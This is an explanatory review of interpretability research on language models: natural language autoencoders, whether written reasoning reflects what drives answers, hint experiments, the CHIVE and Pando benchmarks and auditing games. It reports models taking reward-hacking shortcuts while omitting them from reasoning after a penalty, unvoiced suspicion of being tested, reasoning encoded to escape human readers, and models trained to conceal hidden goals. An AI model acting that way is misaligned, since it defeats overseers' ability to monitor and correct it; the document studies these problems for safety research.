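Denamganaï's tests support the emphasis on themes. A language model wrote a true account of some aspect of a conversation, such as that the user was asking about trademarks, and eight false versions with one or two claims wrong, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark". Automated readers then tried to rank the true account above the false ones. Denamganaï measured their gain on a scale where 0% is the result with evidence from the wrong conversation and 100% is a perfect ranking. A language model that read the autoencoder's descriptions gained 12% for Qwen and about 25%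 for Gemma, compared with 92–100% when it read the conversation itself. On the easier task of matching an account to the right conversation, readers of the Qwen descriptions gained 58–74%. The descriptions are therefore a good source of information about a conversation's topic, but a poor basis for choosing between two similar accounts.

Hypotheses are harder to check by other means when they concern something nobody can observe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method to estimate how often Claude suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and Claude never voiced suspicion on seven of those 10. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

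The researchers supported this result with three comparisons. Flagged responses were more common in evaluations than in ordinary use. Pushing Claude's activations towards a "this is a test" direction made flagged responses more common, and pushing the activations away from it made them less common. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic usually made flagged responses rarer. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would change in the same ways. The comparisons show that something in Claude tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but not that it is a belief about being tested.

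The same difficulty arises with hidden goals and deliberate deception, which are among the main reasons for wanting such a tool. Šekrst and Geld therefore recommend that reports separate the words that identify an activation from claims about its role, and mark those claims as hypotheses until an intervention tests them. They also want every report to give the confabulation rate for claims that readers can check against the text. Claims about the model's reasoning could be wrong more often, since nobody can check them this way.

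Anthropic has continued to use the method in audits. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers used it during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned.

### Attempts to reduce confabulation

In the four-state example, suppose that a description truthfully narrows the text down to a recipe or a contract. The two remaining states, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), average to (0, 0), which is also the reconstructor's best guess without the description, so the partial information gets no reward under the original method. Lek and colleagues changed the reward. Their version, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has it remove the noise. The description now helps because it rules out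 the poem and the weather report.

| Model | Correct classifications, standard | Correct classifications, Flow-NLA | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% | 80.3% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% | 83.8% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Confabulation fell in all three models with little change in classification accuracy. But most claims still lacked support, and explanations can still earn the new reward without being true.

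Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, train a model to recover the source text from an activation, with higher rewards for getting the gist, details, names and numbers right. It answered up to 17.1 percentage points more questions about the gist and 9.3 points more about details than the best competing method, although the main comparison did not include a natural language autoencoder. Its writing also became repetitive, and in one of the final versions more than half of the outputs consisted largely of repeated phrases. The reward penalises false claims about the text, but it does not test claims about what the model being interpreted is doing with the text.

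Dingeto's solution is to retrain the model under study so that chosen facts become easy to read from its activations. In the artificial stories and marketplace scenes, new verbalisers then stated these facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small real language model, they did so only 44–46% of the time. Developers must also choose the facts in advance, so the approach is better for monitoring a known risk than for finding an unknown one.

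Bazzani and Mossing combined three changes to the standard method. Their verbaliser receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, and it also receives a summary of the activations at earlier tokens. Training ends with a brief stage that uses a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. The combination beat the standard method on most of their tests, and the reward for truth substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text.

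Applying that reward throughout training reduced the verbaliser's errors partly by making its claims vaguer. For a text about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the standard verbaliser produced made-up connections to UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The verbaliser trained with the reward throughout produced only a reference to a "likely university setting". A low rate of false claims therefore does not show that descriptions are informative.

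### Longer training and worse auditing scores

Bazzani and Mossing, one of whom also worked on the original method, wanted tests that resemble what an auditor does. Several of their tests on Qwen3-8B concern facts that the model's activations may reflect but that it reports poorly. For example, they asked it when a passage of prose was written, how old a blogger was or what an essay writer's native language was. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from the autoencoder's descriptions than from the text itself. The descriptions therefore improved on a sensible baseline, but a stronger model may not need them, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone.

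Another test used mathematics problems that Qwen had to answer without writing out any steps. The description passed if it mentioned a technique that could plausibly have led to the answer. This criterion is weaker than faithfulness because Qwen may have used a different technique.

Bazzani and Mossing tracked these scores through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, averaged over 12 training runs. All the scores improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the scores for mathematics and for dating prose fell while reconstruction continued to improve. Recovery of secret words kept improving for most of training, and the scores for bloggers' ages and for detecting the influence of a misleading hint stayed roughly flat.

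They suggest that the verbaliser drops information useful to an auditor when other information improves reconstruction more. Descriptions have a limited length, so the verbaliser may leave out a phrase about a text's period in order to describe its last few words more closely. The scores might instead be flat because the activations contain little of the relevant information.

A developer who keeps the version with the highest FVE may therefore have a worse tool for some audits than a version from a fifth of the way through training. Bazzani and Mossing recommend testing each version on a wide range of tasks with known answers, especially tasks that resemble the audits it will be used for.

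## A language model's written account of its own reasoning

Natural language autoencoders need access to a model's activations. Most users don't have that access and can only read what the model writes. Many language models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and nearly all will explain an answer on request. Both kinds of text read like a person's reasons, but they are evidence of different things.

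### Reasoning before an answer and explanations after it

Let *x* be the question, *r* the written reasoning, *y* the answer and *e* an explanation that the user requests afterwards. Since each token depends on the text before it, the probability of the whole text is

P(*r* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *r*) × P(*e* | *x*, *r*, *y*)

The reasoning comes before the answer and can influence it. Researchers can test whether a written step mattered by changing it and checking whether the answer changes. But the answer also depends directly on the question, so something in the question can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence that a factor it mentions affected the answer than that a factor it omits did not.

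An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it. The explanation may still be correct, but on its own it is evidence only of how the model justifies such an answer. Claude's account of carrying the one was this kind of explanation.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of text in one experiment. They asked three open models for 50 different lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. One item almost always appeared in each list, such as Einstein among the scientists. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, that it should avoid Einstein, for either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name). Finally, they asked the model why it had left Einstein out.

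| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the expected item, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Lists with the expected item, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Lists with the expected item, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Explanations that gave the extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Explanations that gave the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

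The inserted sentence changed most of the lists, so written reasoning can influence an answer. When the model later explained its lists, it seldom gave the inserted reason, especially if that reason was extreme. In a typical explanation, it claimed that the list favoured scientists who did most of their work in the 20th century.

The last two rows probably understate how often the explanations were accurate. They seem to include every list, even those that still contained Einstein and so had no omission to explain. For DeepSeek-R1, leaving out those lists could raise the figure for plausible reasons from 35% to as much as 63%. The figure for extreme reasons would rise only from 5% to 7%, so the main finding still holds.

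Hao and colleagues also report that directions associated with sycophancy and deception became strongly active while the models wrote unrelated explanations. As with the "deception" in Claude's response to the rigged calculator, this doesn't establish that the models intended to deceive.

### The hint experiment

To find out whether reasoning omits something that influenced the answer, researchers plant a hint. They first ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say A. They then ask it again with a hint that points to C, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the answer changes to C, they check whether the text says that the hint played a part:

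acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose text credits the hint / all answers that changed to the hinted option

The hint is a planted ground truth, and comparing the two runs gives strong but imperfect evidence that the model used it. A model that is unsure may switch to C by chance, in which case it has no influence to acknowledge. Counting these switches makes the measured rate of acknowledgment too low.

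*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested how often two models' written reasoning mentioned a hint they had used to reach an answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate completeness.

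Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), most of them newer. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. Some hints appealed to the user's opinion or to consistency with an earlier answer. Others put the answer in metadata or grading code, marked it with a visual pattern, or presented it as information obtained unethically. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 (29%) of the 35,856 runs with a hint.

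The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended more on the model's family and training method than on its size. Hints that appealed to consistency had the lowest rate, 35.5%, followed by hints based on the user's opinion, at 53.9%.

The low rates from 2025 are therefore not typical of all reasoning models. But small differences between models mean little, because it is often unclear whether a text credits a hint. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on the user's opinion, the methods in one comparison agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

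The results also don't cover the leading closed models. Their developers show users a summary instead of the full reasoning, so outside researchers can't check what the original text mentioned.

How often a model's written reasoning mentions an influence also depends on the kind of influence. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints in its written reasoning 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Perhaps a misleading hint needs discussion because it conflicts with the other steps, while a helpful one fits in without comment. If so, an average over all hints may be a poor guide to how often written reasoning would reveal a harmful influence.

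### When written reasoning is informative

Final answers leave out much of what the reasoning mentions. In a keyword search of Young's data, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their output. But the answers may omit the hint simply because they are usually much shorter than the reasoning and leave most of it out. Measuring how often answers repeat other, equally important considerations would help test this. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

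*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) breaks this gap down by type of hint. On average, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not in 72.2% of cases for consistency, 62.7% for unethically obtained information and 38.7% for the user's opinion. Models differed widely. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figure for the user's opinion was 97.6% (80 of 82 cases).

A model's written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even when it is incomplete. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a monitor doesn't need a perfect record of the model's computation, as long as the text correlates with the behaviour it is meant to detect.

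The correlation should be strongest when a model can't do the task without writing out intermediate steps, because the information then has to pass through the text. A model can follow a hint without such steps, since it can take the answer straight from the question. Hint experiments are therefore a hard test of written reasoning, and a harmful plan with many steps would presumably leave more evidence. But people may not be able to read that evidence. Young reports that Roger and Greenblatt have shown that models can encode reasoning in ordinary-looking text so that a human reader misses it.

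Written reasoning also becomes less informative when training rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, as an accident at Google showed. Chen, Benton and colleagues found a related problem when the reward did not depend on the reasoning. After reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, their written reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

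During training, a model may learn to earn a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a program can pass its tests by recognising them and returning the expected results. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning.

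Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose that the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the figures then imply:

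| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

A monitor that counted mentioned shortcuts would have recorded a fall of about 10%, and one that counted suspicious words a fall of 61%. On either measure, the model would have appeared to be improving while it took more shortcuts. The model still mentioned most shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning had become less informative but not useless.

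A simple example shows why a penalty can have this effect. Suppose a solution earns 1 point if it passes the tests, honest attempts pass 60% of the time and shortcuts always pass. Suppose also that the model loses 0.5 points if it mentions a shortcut in its reasoning. An honest attempt then earns 0.6 points on average and a shortcut the model mentions earns 0.5, but a shortcut it doesn't mention still earns 1.

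Google also examined a comparable run in which the scorer could not see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

The reasoning's better appearance mainly showed that the training had worked, as with attention weights trained to match human highlights. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can still penalise shortcuts they find in the solution itself and keep the reasoning as a separate source of evidence.

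A model might also leave things out without any such penalty. Cheng reports that Gemini models score better than OpenAI's on CoTControl, a benchmark that measures how well models can control what appears in their reasoning. Having this ability doesn't show that the models hide anything in ordinary use.

### Whether readers notice wrong answers

Even a complete account of the reasoning may not help a reader judge the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* with high-school graduates and problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

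The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Each correct judgement earned a 25-cent bonus. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either the full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments afterwards.

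| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their table supports this only weakly. Participants who saw the full reasoning accepted many more correct answers than those who saw only the answer, but no more wrong ones. The one-sided argument for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points.

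The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Every kind of explanation lowered it a little. It was 47.3% for participants who saw no explanation, and in the other groups it ranged from 40.9% with arguments on both sides to 43.9% with the argument for the answer.

Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of up to about 14 points between two groups could easily be due to chance. The true margin is probably wider, because each participant made several judgements. All the differences for wrong answers, including the advantage of showing both sides, are well within this margin. The increase in accepted correct answers with full reasoning, from 60.4% to 75.0%, is about as large as the margin. The safest conclusion is that no explanation made participants good at this task, since even the best groups were only about 60% accurate and guessing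 would give 50%.

The participants' ratings give clearer evidence that an explanation can be convincing without being faithful. After each problem, they said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the arguments for the answer and only 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. Yet DeepSeek V3 wrote those arguments for answers that a different model had produced, and the reasoning texts came from that model. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) also reports that people found summaries and later explanations easier to follow than DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning.

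Participants relied heavily on this feeling of understanding. They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they rated the full reasoning as helpful, compared with 35.6% when they didn't. The published rates imply that about 55% of the answers whose reasoning they rated as helpful were correct, compared with about 44% of the others. So the feeling was a weak sign that an answer was correct, but participants gave it far too much weight.

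An explanation that argues both sides may suit someone deciding whether to accept an answer, though a larger study would need to confirm this. It can't show how the model reached the answer, because it isn't an account of that process. Evidence about the answer itself, such as sources, may help the reader more. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources made them rely less on incorrect ones. As in the 200-person study of image explanations, asking readers whether they liked an explanation would not have revealed whether it helped them.

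### Training models to explain themselves accurately

Google's accident rewarded reasoning for leaving something out. Developers can also reward an explanation for matching a measurement. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used the results of other interpretability methods as ground truth. They kept the model under study fixed and trained a copy of it, the explainer, to predict three kinds of result:

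- the label of a sparse autoencoder feature, given the feature's direction
- whether and how the answer changes after activation patching
- whether and how the answer changes when a hint is removed from the question

The hint task resembles the hint experiment. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, chosen so that the hint changed the model's answer about half the time. An explanation counted as an exact match only if it correctly predicted both whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be.

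| Explainer for Qwen3-8B | Exact matches, hint removed | Exact matches, activation patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without training | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.0% |

Without training, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases. Training made its predictions far more accurate, and it did better than Llama, a different model given the same training. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internal workings to explain itself.

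A simpler possibility for the hint task is that a copy of Qwen predicts what Qwen would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question. It would then be simulating the original, not reporting on a process it had observed. This distinction matters if the user hopes the explainer will reveal parts of the computation that nobody has measured, but not if the user only wants to know whether the hint affected the answer.

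The feature task gives more information about generalisation. Li and colleagues trained explainers on features of Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on held-out features, on whole activations, and on differences between two activations. The table gives simulation scores, which are correlations between the strengths predicted from each description and the true strengths.

| Explainer for Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Whole activations | Differences between activations |
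|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five attempts | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

The trained copy did best in all three columns, even though its training had included neither whole activations nor differences. It therefore learned more than a list of labels. But its gain over the untrained model was a moderate 0.07 to 0.11. Qwen's descriptions were nearly as good for new features but much worse for whole activations and differences. Similarity between the two models seems to matter more than size, because the much larger Llama-3.1-70B also did worse than the trained copy on those two tasks.

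The Llama explainer reached 71% to 89% of its final scores with only 0.8% of the training features. Errors in the labels did not limit it completely, since its descriptions of new features scored slightly higher than the original labels (0.45 against 0.43).

An explainer that matches its ground truth perfectly also reproduces the flaws in that ground truth. A feature's label may fit even if the network doesn't use the feature, and a patch may work through an unusual route. Removing a hint avoids both problems because it changes only the input and directly tests whether the hint affected the answer.

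Li and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each of the three tasks. Their results therefore don't show that a model trained to report the effect of hints would also describe its features accurately, or give a true account of a long chain of reasoning. The hint task used one kind of question and one form of hint, and it tested only the model's immediate answer. A natural extension would be to train on the outcomes of a wider range of changes to the input.

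Li and colleagues warn that more accurate self-explanations could lead people to rely on them too much, and they recommend validating them with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. If a user suspects that a hint in the prompt influenced the answer, they can check the model's explanation by deleting the hint and asking the question again.

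## Interpretability tools tested on predicting a model's behaviour

An explanation that gives the cause of a model's answer implies what the model would do without that cause. Anyone who can run the model can check this, for example by deleting a hint and asking the question again. Two benchmarks from 2026, CHIVE and Pando, use this idea to test tools that read a model's internal states. Most of the tools did not improve predictions of the model's behaviour, although some of them had helped investigators find behaviours that experimenters had hidden in models.

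### Explanations as predictions

An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. For the invented loan classifier, someone given the explanation "refused because she applied at night" would correctly predict that the bank would approve the same application at noon. If the explanation were "refused because of high debt", they would wrongly predict that the bank would approve the applicant if she had no debts.

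Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied this test to GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations of their own answers. If a model says eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say penguins can fly too. In a real case, GPT-4 said a bacon sandwich would be hard to get in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but then said pork belly would not be hard to find there.

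For each explanation, language models wrote several related questions. Annotators, or GPT-4 in their place, then judged which answer the explanation implied, if any. The main measure was

precision = questions where the implied answer matches the model's answer / questions for which the explanation implies an answer

Precision was between 77% and 84% on yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. Reasoning written before the answer did no better than explanations written after it. When the researchers made a model explain the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can detect bad explanations.

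People's plausibility ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012). Different people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.388, so noise in the ratings is unlikely to explain the near-zero correlation with precision.

A reader might have guessed many of the answers without the explanations, so a precision of 80% does not show that the explanations helped. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a procedure that also measures accuracy without the explanation. A predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and guesses the model's new answer. It then guesses again with the explanation. The difference in accuracy is the explanation's uplift. The same comparison works for an interpretability tool if its output replaces the explanation.

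### Behaviours found in real conversations

Most tests of this kind have used planted hints, because finding natural behaviours and establishing their causes is laborious. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this work with a four-step program called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

1. The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
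2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30% of them. For each one, it writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response.
3. Opus proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt, usually 10 to 15 times. The model answers each edited prompt 30 times, and another language model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
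4. Opus reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the proposed explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With the values 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the wrong range, typically with max as the upper limit. When Opus renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently misled Gemma. Removing the rest of the script made little difference, as Gemma was still wrong about 93% of the time.

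Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. With 30 responses to each version, the standard error of the difference is at most

√(0.5²/30 + 0.5²/30) ≈ 0.13

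or 13 points, so a change of 50 points is very unlikely to be an accident. The false claims come from hypotheses that Opus had thought worth testing, which makes them hard to dismiss at a glance. The explanations that Opus wrote play no part in the scoring, so errors in them don't matter.

The main test used 1,294 claims about Gemma. For each claim, a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one of three tools. These were a sparse autoencoder, which listed labelled features, a natural language autoencoder, which described activations in English, and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

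The scores below are the chance that a predictor gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

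None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues tried other numbers of calls and token positions, a second target model (Qwen3-8B) and a version of it that reasons before answering. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool. The tools still didn't help, even on the full set of 4,433 claims about Gemma, before the researchers removed those with vague causes, unrepeatable results or edits that changed several things at once. The tools may still have a very small benefit, but there is no evidence of a useful one.

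### Cause and effect without the link

The tools did influence the predictors. The natural language autoencoder changed Opus's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than 80% of these changes were towards "the edit has no effect". Accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

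The tools' outputs almost always covered both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but did not connect the two. A language model searched the natural language autoencoder's descriptions for explicit statements that one caused the other, and found them for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). When the search covered the descriptions for every token, the figure rose only to 1.2%, so poor choice of tokens was not the reason.

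Weaker clues were more common, but they also appeared in many cases where the edit had no effect. At least one description seemed to support the proposed cause for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Adding these clues to the predictions made from the conversation alone raised the score by only 0.001, apparently because the predictor could find the same evidence in the conversation.

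In one earlier run, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The proposed edit added a reminder that the chatbot must reply in natural language. None of the descriptions reflected the difference between models that can and can't generate text, so the predictor correctly predicted that the reminder would not help.

In the other case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions at that word were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly inferred that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the predictor had noticed that the name appeared only in the default setting and had answered correctly.

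### Planted rules and the elicitation confounder

CHIVE's behaviours are natural, so nobody knows their full causes. In *Pando*, the experimenters know the exact rule behind each model's answers. They trained 720 copies of the small language model Gemma 2 2B to answer yes or no according to hidden decision trees. Each input has ten labelled fields, such as a car's brand, colour and price, and each tree uses between one and four of them. For example, a model might flag a policy violation if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

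The researchers also controlled how the models explained their behaviour. They trained a third of the models to give the true rule as their reason and another third to cite a different rule that shared no fields with the true one. The rest received no training in explanation.

GPT-5.1 received a model's answers to ten inputs, sometimes with one additional source of information, and guessed the rule behind them. GPT-4.1 then used that rule to predict the model's answers to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

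| Additional information | Models with true explanations | Models without trained explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

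Relevance patching changes the gradient calculation using rules similar to those of layer-wise relevance propagation. The logit lens treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and converts them into next-word predictions. Circuit tracing estimates how internal features influence one another and the output.

When a model explained itself truthfully, asking it was the best method. Otherwise, the two gradient-based methods gave gains of about 3 to 5 points, and the other tools gave no reliable gain. The margins of error are about 2 points, so the differences among those other tools mean little.

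*Pando* uses the term elicitation confounder for the problem that the three groups of models expose. If an investigator could have learned the rule by questioning the model, her success with an interpretability tool is not evidence that she needed access to the model's internals. The paper also proves a limit on what a tool can add. Let *I* be the information that the tool's output carries about the model's answer to a new input, beyond the example answers, the model's explanation and the new input itself. For the best possible predictor,

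gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I*/2)

The gain is at most the square root of half the additional information, *I*. *I* is measured in natural units, and the result of a fair coin toss carries 0.69 of them. An *I* of 0.005 limits the gain to 5 percentage points. If the output contains nothing new, the gain is zero.

Real predictors are not ideal, however, and may gain from a tool that only draws attention to what they have overlooked. The results hint at this. A simple program searched for decision trees that fitted the ten examples and let them vote on each new input. It reached 77.1% for the models without trained explanations and 78.5% for those with false ones, about as good as the gradient-based methods, without using the model's internals. The program had an advantage because it searched only for decision trees, and the rule was a decision tree. Still, part of the tools' improvement over GPT-5.1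 could presumably have come from better use of the examples.

Relevance patching helped the investigator identify which fields mattered. For the models without trained explanations, the investigator's F1 for naming the right fields was 78.4% with relevance patching, 68.0% with the voting program and 61.6% with the examples alone. Much of this advantage disappeared in the final predictions because the investigator also had to find the exact thresholds. When the rule had four fields, the investigator predicted only 57% to 61% of the answers, whichever method it used. Relevance patching helped most when examples were scarce, adding about 10 points with only three examples for models whose explanations were absent or false.

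The researchers examined how much each method's importance scores reflected the rule. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching and 19% for the plain gradient, but at most about 2% for the other methods they analysed. With the logit lens, 47% of the variation depended on which field was being scored, so "brand" might score high in every model, whether or not the rule used it.

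A gradient estimates how the output would change if the input changed slightly, which is close to what the investigator needs to predict. A list of active features shows her what the model represents about the car, including facts that do not affect its answer. The CHIVE descriptions have a similar weakness.

*Pando* is a narrow test. The model is small and every relevant factor appears in the prompt under its own label, so the success of gradients may not carry over to long conversations. But the setting is also easy, which makes the other tools' failure more worrying.

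### Auditing games

The same kinds of tools have a better record in auditing games. In these games, experimenters train a model to have a behaviour and conceal it, and investigators try to identify it. In Anthropic's concealed-goal experiment, three of four teams discovered the goal.

Activation oracles became known through such games. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models on about a million questions about another model's activations. The questions asked what instructions the model had received, whether a text had some property such as positive sentiment, and which words came before or after the activations. To put an activation *v* into the oracle's prompt, a program scales it and adds it to the oracle's own state *h* at a placeholder token:

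*h*<sub>new</sub> = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖

The scaling gives the added activation the same length as the state already there. The user then asks a question in plain English.

One test used 20 models trained to play Taboo, in which each model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed a secret instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracle's training included no activations from models with secrets. However, on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the best method that needed no access to activations did better than the oracle.

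*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. Some models learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and others from conversations demonstrating it. All were then trained, weakly or strongly, not to confess. An investigator program based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

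Five tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and with the weaker form of concealment. On models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger form of concealment, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The best tools overall used no activations and instead had a helper model write many varied prompts. The most successful version asked the model to continue raw text and raised success from 35.5% to 58.0%.

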